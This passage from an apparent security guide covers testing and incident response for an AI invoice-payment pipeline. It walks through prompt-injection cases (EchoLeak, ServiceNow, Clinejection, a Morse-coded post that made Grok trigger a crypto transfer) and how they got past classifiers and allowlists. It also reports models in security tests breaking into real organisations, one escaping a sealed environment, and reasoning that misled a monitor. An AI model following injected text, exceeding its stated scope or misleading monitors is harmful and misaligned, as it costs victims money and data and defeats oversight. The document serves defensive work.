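| Attempts | Equal difficulty | Two groups | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63.0% |

Other mixtures would fit too. Attacks on the harder group might succeed once in 10,000 attempts, so a test with 100 attempts would almost never record a success. Attempts may also resemble one another, so an idea that fails once in a scenario would tend to keep failing there.

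The 63% average can be badly misleading for a single pipeline. A supplier who sends 100 poisoned invoices will almost certainly succeed if the invoice pipeline resembles the easier group, and almost certainly fail if it resembles the harder one. Only a test of the pipeline itself can show which group it resembles.

If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds in a test, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So a company needs about 300 attacks, all unsuccessful, before it can claim a rate below 1%, and the claim covers only attackers as skilled as those in the test.

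### A test of the invoice pipeline

The test should run on a copy of the pipeline with a dummy payment system and mail server. These settings would be a reasonable start:

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | All prompts, rules, model names and tool descriptions, but no keys. A second round tells the attacker only whether the money arrived |
| Entry points | Email subject and body, PDF text, file name, contract clause, vendor registration form, tool description, error message |
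| Attacker's goals | Pay a new account, overpay, pay twice, leak a contract, falsify the summary, halt payments |
| Attempts | 100 for each pair of entry point and goal, with success rates after 1, 10 and 100 |
| Utility | 300 honest invoices, some with unusual layouts or ordinary instructions, processed with and without attacks under way |
| Approvals | Requests per 100 invoices, and the share of invoices that need none |
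| Cost | Model calls, time and money per invoice |

Eight entry points and six goals make 48 pairs. At 100 attempts per pair, one round takes 4,800 attempts and costs 480 dollars, assuming 10 cents per attempt. Covering every entry point makes sense because Fu and colleagues found that the same words can fail as an attack in a document but succeed in an error message.

An attacker who knows the rules won't try to change the account number, because it is taken from the vendor record. They will target whatever the rules leave open, such as the amount. People can write the first attacks, and an automated attacker can then vary them. Connecting one takes little work, since AutoPI, for example, needs only a function that lists the scenarios and another that plants a text, runs the target once, and returns the outcome with a record of what the agent did.

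Each attack should start from a fresh copy of the pipeline, except in tests of memory, which should continue through later honest invoices. The team should also repeat the test with each control switched off in turn. Suppose the account rule blocks every redirected payment, but the models try to make one in 40 of 100 attacks. The company then knows how much protection it would lose if somebody misconfigured that rule.

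The test must count harm done through permitted actions, which a check for forbidden tool calls alone could miss. *APEX-Harm* (2026) gives examples. Claude Opus 5 read a note asking it to save its final answer in a shared folder, took the request for part of its task and saved the answer there. A helper program sent GPT-6 Astra an error message asking for the ID of an email containing a one-time password, and the agent searched the mailbox and supplied the ID. Both agents scored 0.833 on the user's task, so someone checking their work might have noticed nothing wrong.

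In the invoice pipeline, the equivalents are an inflated amount within the contract's limit and a second bill under a new number. The report should therefore give the money lost as well as the success rate. An attack that works half the time and gains 20 euros matters less than one that works once in 200 attempts and takes all the money left in the contract.

When an agent pays a supplier 4,900 euros during a test, it can be hard to tell whether injected text caused the payment or the supplier charged that much. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a study of attacks on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, counts an attack as successful only if the record links the agent's action to the injected text. A difference from a run without the attack isn't enough, because agents' actions vary between runs anyway. Even so, human reviewers, helped by a model, rejected 29 cases that the automatic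 judge had accepted. A builder can make the link easier to see by using an unusual amount, such as 4,913.37 euros, that appears only in the injected text.

Tests should report utility under attack separately from the attack success rate. In *INFUSE*, only 8.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share of tasks it completed dropped from 75.0% to 52.6% during the attacks. In a payment pipeline, a drop like that would delay payments to honest suppliers.

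The company should rerun the test whenever it changes a model, a prompt, a tool or a rule. Old attacks can show whether a repaired weakness has returned. Each round also needs new attacks, or the test will gradually become a fixed list of old ones.

### Why one agent's score isn't the pipeline's risk

Multiplying the attack success rates of the models along a path can understate the risk, because models tend to fail on the same text. In the Arena's transfer results, text that broke the strongest model worked on each of the others at least 44% of the time. For three models with Arena rates of 0.5%, 4.8% and 8.5%, multiplying the rates gives about 0.002%, or one attempt in 49,000. Using 44% for the second and third models gives 0.5% × 44% × 44%, or about 0.1%, which is roughly 50 times higher. This higher figure is only an illustration, because in a real pipeline each model rewrites the text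 before the next one reads it.

The models' published rates also describe text that arrives from outside the pipeline. The payments agent in the original pipeline gets its orders from the planner and has good reason to obey them, so its resistance to a suspicious web page is weak evidence that it would question a polite request from the planner to pay 4,200 euros. Several entry points increase the total risk further, and so do notes that carry a failed attempt into the next day's work.

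Other parts of the pipeline can make a model's test score almost irrelevant. If the pipeline takes the account number from the vendor record, a model that obeys every injection still can't redirect a payment. However, the model will pass on an inflated price printed in the invoice's usual price field, even if its score is perfect.

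## Responding to a compromised component

A pipeline that does well in tests can still fail against a real attacker, so a company following zero trust plans as if one had already got in. Research offers less help with responding to a compromise than with preventing one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, describes recovery as the remaining challenge because most systems only detect or block unsafe behaviour.

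Suppose the company still runs the original invoice pipeline, without the account rule, and its planner keeps notes. An attacker who has broken into Acme's mailbox sends a poisoned invoice. The pipeline pays 4,200 euros to the attacker's account, XX-9902, and the planner writes a note that Acme has changed banks. Acme's next two invoices are genuine, but the pipeline schedules those payments to XX-9902 too because of the note. Three weeks later, Acme phones to ask for its money. By then, two payments have gone out, and the third, for 3,100 euros, is due the next day.

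### Stopping the agents and revoking their credentials

The company should first stop the work at the enforcement point, which can refuse every tool call the agents make. Telling the planner to stop would rely on a component the attacker may control. The clerk cancels the 3,100-euro payment and phones the bank about the other two, while new invoices wait in the mailbox.

For hidden compromises that stay inactive until triggered, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cutting off outgoing network traffic, disabling automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only. These measures work even if nobody knows yet where the compromise is. Staff should isolate the affected machines but not wipe them. Before repairs begin, investigators should copy the logs and record fingerprints of the models, prompts, tool descriptions and memory files.

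The second step is to revoke credentials. Tokens made from the clerk's run token can outlive it, so the authorization server needs its own record of which token each one came from. The one-minute payment tokens will expire before anyone can revoke them, so long-lived credentials, such as the agents' certificates, the mailbox password and the keys for the model vendors, matter more. The provisioning service must also refuse to renew the planner's certificate, or the planner will soon have a new one. Finally, someone should try every old credential against the real service to confirm that it no longer works.

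### Tracing what the attack reached

Investigators then work backwards from a bad payment to find where the attacker's text came in. From that point, they list everything the text could have influenced.

The first payment traces back through the planner and the intake agent to the PDF. The other two trace back to genuine invoices with the right account number. Investigators can explain these two payments only if the log records that the planner had read its note about Acme and which document the note came from.

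The forward trace can produce a long list. If the planner loads all its notes for every invoice, the false note was in its context for everything it did afterwards, which at 200 invoices a day makes about 3,000 suspect invoices in three weeks. If it loads only the notes about the current supplier, only Acme's invoices are suspect. A program can also compare all 3,000 payment orders with the vendor records in seconds and find the three that named the wrong account, including the one the clerk cancelled. The comparison wouldn't find other damage, such as inflated amounts or leaked contracts, so the rest of the list still needs checking.

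Ordinary agent logs often lack the detail needed to trace an attack back to its source. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an incident in GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports. The log showed that the poisoned content had probably come from the knowledge base, but not which code had read it in. Outside content might have entered through any of 1,895 calls in the program's source code, and the log ruled out only 377. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

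Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that groups code by the kind of source it handles, so an analyst can limit a search to code that reads from a knowledge base. In case studies of eight incidents in five applications, it narrowed the search to the one correct call each time. It covers only applications where ordinary code decides the order of the steps. That would include the redrawn invoice pipeline but not the original, where a model decides the order.

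### Removing the poison and replaying the work

The fourth step is to remove or relabel everything the attack contaminated. The company deletes the false note from the planner's memory, along with any notes made from it, and keeps a copy as evidence. The payment records have to stay, but staff should mark the three entries as fraudulent. Otherwise, a check that compares new payments with past ones might accept XX-9902 as Acme's usual account. The finance department also needs a correction to the summaries it received.

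Restoring the whole memory from a backup is quick, but last week's backup already contains the false note, and one from a month ago lacks every good note written since. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends rebuilding memories from records that show where each item came from. It also advises keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration, because an attack may target the backups too.

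The last step is to replay the logs, which can mean two things:

- Staff can run the recorded tool calls through the repaired rules. This gives the same answer every time and shows whether the new account rule would have blocked all three payments. Running every call from the past year may also uncover earlier thefts.
- Staff can give the original inputs to the models again. This shows whether the attack still influences them, but models vary between runs, so one harmless result proves little.

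Both need a dummy payment system, or the replay could pay the attacker again. The company can then restore access gradually, for example by letting the pipeline read invoices for a day before it may pay any, and capping payments for the first week.

The redrawn pipeline would need much less cleanup because it stores no notes. If an attacker took over the intake agent, investigators would mainly have to compare the amounts it had returned with the original PDFs.

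### What to record beforehand

| Record | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Each token's identifier, its holder and the token it came from | Revoking everything an agent passed on |
| Each model call's full input and output, with the source of every passage and note | Tracing in both directions |
| Each change to a store, with the old version and the call that made it | Removing poison and restoring good data |
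| Each tool call's final arguments, the policy decision and the tool's reply | Finding the damage and replaying the calls |
| The versions of models, prompts, tool descriptions and rules in use | Replaying under the same conditions |
| Each sandbox's network connections | Finding leaks that bypassed the tools |

Code outside the agents should write these records to a place where no agent can change them. The company has to keep them for longer than an attack might go unnoticed, which was three weeks in the example and could easily be months. Cai and colleagues mention overhead and privacy as reasons companies switch off complete logging. The privacy concern is serious here because the log would contain every contract the retrieval agent had read, so the log needs its own strict access rules and should hold token identifiers instead of the tokens.

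### Two demonstrations from 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an email, an attack they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how it worked:

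1. The email repeated its instructions under many headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.
2. When an employee asked one of these questions, Copilot read the email alongside the company's internal data.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image in its answer.
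4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

Four safeguards failed. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because the instructions seemed to be for the employee and never mentioned AI. A filter that removed outside links missed links written in an alternative form. The browser accepted images only from listed domains, but a Microsoft Teams address on the list would fetch pages from anywhere, so the allowlist failed much as Claude Cowork's did. Copilot didn't cite the email as a source because the email included an instruction not to mention it.

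Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had affected no customers. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first real-world exploit of its kind. The attack targeted a real product, but researchers carried it out.

The second demonstration involved ServiceNow, which sells companies software for handling support tickets. The security firm AppOmni, in research that The Hacker News (2025) covered in November, created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket with instructions to copy a confidential ticket's contents into the new one, and to find other agents if necessary. When an administrator had a simple categorising agent process the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which could edit records and copied the confidential text to where the attacker could read it. In other tests, AppOmni got agents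 to email data out and to make a user an administrator.

The access rules stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket directly, but not the agents, which ran with the administrator's rights. ServiceNow's injection protection was on throughout. The rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads would have blocked the copying. AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams, so that weak ones can't recruit strong ones, and having a person supervise powerful tools. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as designed and clarified its documentation.

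### Two attacks that did damage in 2026

Cline is an AI coding tool with millions of users. In December 2025, its developers added an agent that read every issue filed on the project's public GitHub page. The agent could run commands, and the software pasted each issue's title into the agent's prompt. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* showed that a title could make the agent install an attacker's package. The package could then plant files in a cache shared with the program that published Cline's nightly test versions. That program held tokens that could also publish the normal version.

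Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026 and got no response from Cline's developers until he published it on February 9. Within about half an hour of publication, they removed the agent. They also replaced their tokens, but they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line version. According to Cline's post-mortem, quoted by skybrian-links, the developers had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one. An anonymous emailer told Khan on February 10 that the stolen credentials still worked. He passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

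On February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). OpenClaw isn't malicious, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* notes that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. The entry point is uncertain. Khan calls the issue-reading agent the most obvious path, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* uses public archives to identify an account, "glthub-actions", that opened and closed test issues on January 31.

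The other case involved two agents from different companies. Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions on request, and it had assigned a wallet to the account of Grok, the AI on the social network X. In May 2026, an attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok decoded it and publicly replied with a plain request for Bankrbot to send 3 billion tokens to the attacker, and Bankrbot sent them. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts their value at roughly $155,000 to $200,000. Bankr's developer said 80% had been returned. CryptoSlate reconstructed the attack from posts on X because the attacker's original message was no longer available.

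The request came from Grok's real account, so checking the sender's identity would not have helped. An earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but the developers lost that rule when they rewrote the software. A test suite that reran old attacks after every change would probably have caught the omission. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the transfer even without the rule.

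### When the only boundary is in the prompt

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Nobody had injected any instructions. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

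The incidents caused real damage. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls this the most serious impact of the first three incidents.

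The prompts described a boundary that nothing enforced. An invoice pipeline has the same weakness if its only protection is an instruction to the planner never to pay a new account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company relied largely on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the isolation before each evaluation, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

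Better wording may help, but it doesn't create a boundary. In a later simulation that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. Enforced boundaries can fail too. OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Anthropic has therefore added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

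Anthropic's investigation initially missed the fourth incident because its first search covered only about 141,000 runs that staff believed could have had internet access. Other runs also had access, and the incident was among them. A second search started from 481 million transcripts and looked for direct signs of a connection, such as public network addresses. It found no further cases of similar severity.

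The other mistake was to trust the models' own explanations. In July, Anthropic concluded from the models' written reasoning that they had believed they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that conclusion in September. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 attacked about as readily as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's new monitors, which classified the run as simulated and would have missed the attack. Investigators should work mainly from what an agent did and treat its stated reasons as leads to check.

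### Which control would have stopped each case

| Case | Harm | What failed | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | None known | Injection classifier, link filter, domain allowlist | Answers without automatically loaded images |
| ServiceNow | None, a demonstration | Injection protection, default grouping of agents | Limiting the agents to the ticket author's rights |
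| Cline | About 4,000 unwanted installations | Broad tools, a shared cache, token revocation | No command line for the issue-reading agent, or a test of the old token |
| Grok and Bankrbot | At least 155,000 dollars taken, 80% returned | A rule lost in a rewrite | Approved recipients and a spending limit |
| Claude security tests | Break-ins at real organisations | Network isolation | A firewall, tested from inside before each run |

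The last column is a judgement based on how each attack worked, because nobody has published a rerun of all five with these controls in place. None of the proposed controls requires a model to recognise an attack.

### Incidents that nobody reports

These cases can't show how often attackers hijack agents. Researchers routinely publish demonstrations, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four teams that broke agents within ten days in July 2026. Companies that lose money to attacks have less reason to publish. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents, and they report at least 21 multistage attacks in their abstract but 15 in their introduction. Both figures mix demonstrations with real attacks, so they are evidence only of what attackers can do.

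Some victims don't notice break-ins, including the two organisations that Anthropic first reached after its tests. The Cline and Grok attacks left traces on a public registry and a public blockchain, but a fraudulent payment inside a company may look like any other payment. If victims noticed one attack in five and published one in ten of those, two published cases would represent 100 attacks. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they may be changing, since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack agents this way.

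Incident reports also give a distorted picture of defences, because a control that fails is more likely to make the news than one that blocks a payment. The table therefore can't show which controls work most often. A company can get better evidence about its own pipeline by recording every blocked call and having someone investigate at least a sample to see whether an attacker was behind them.
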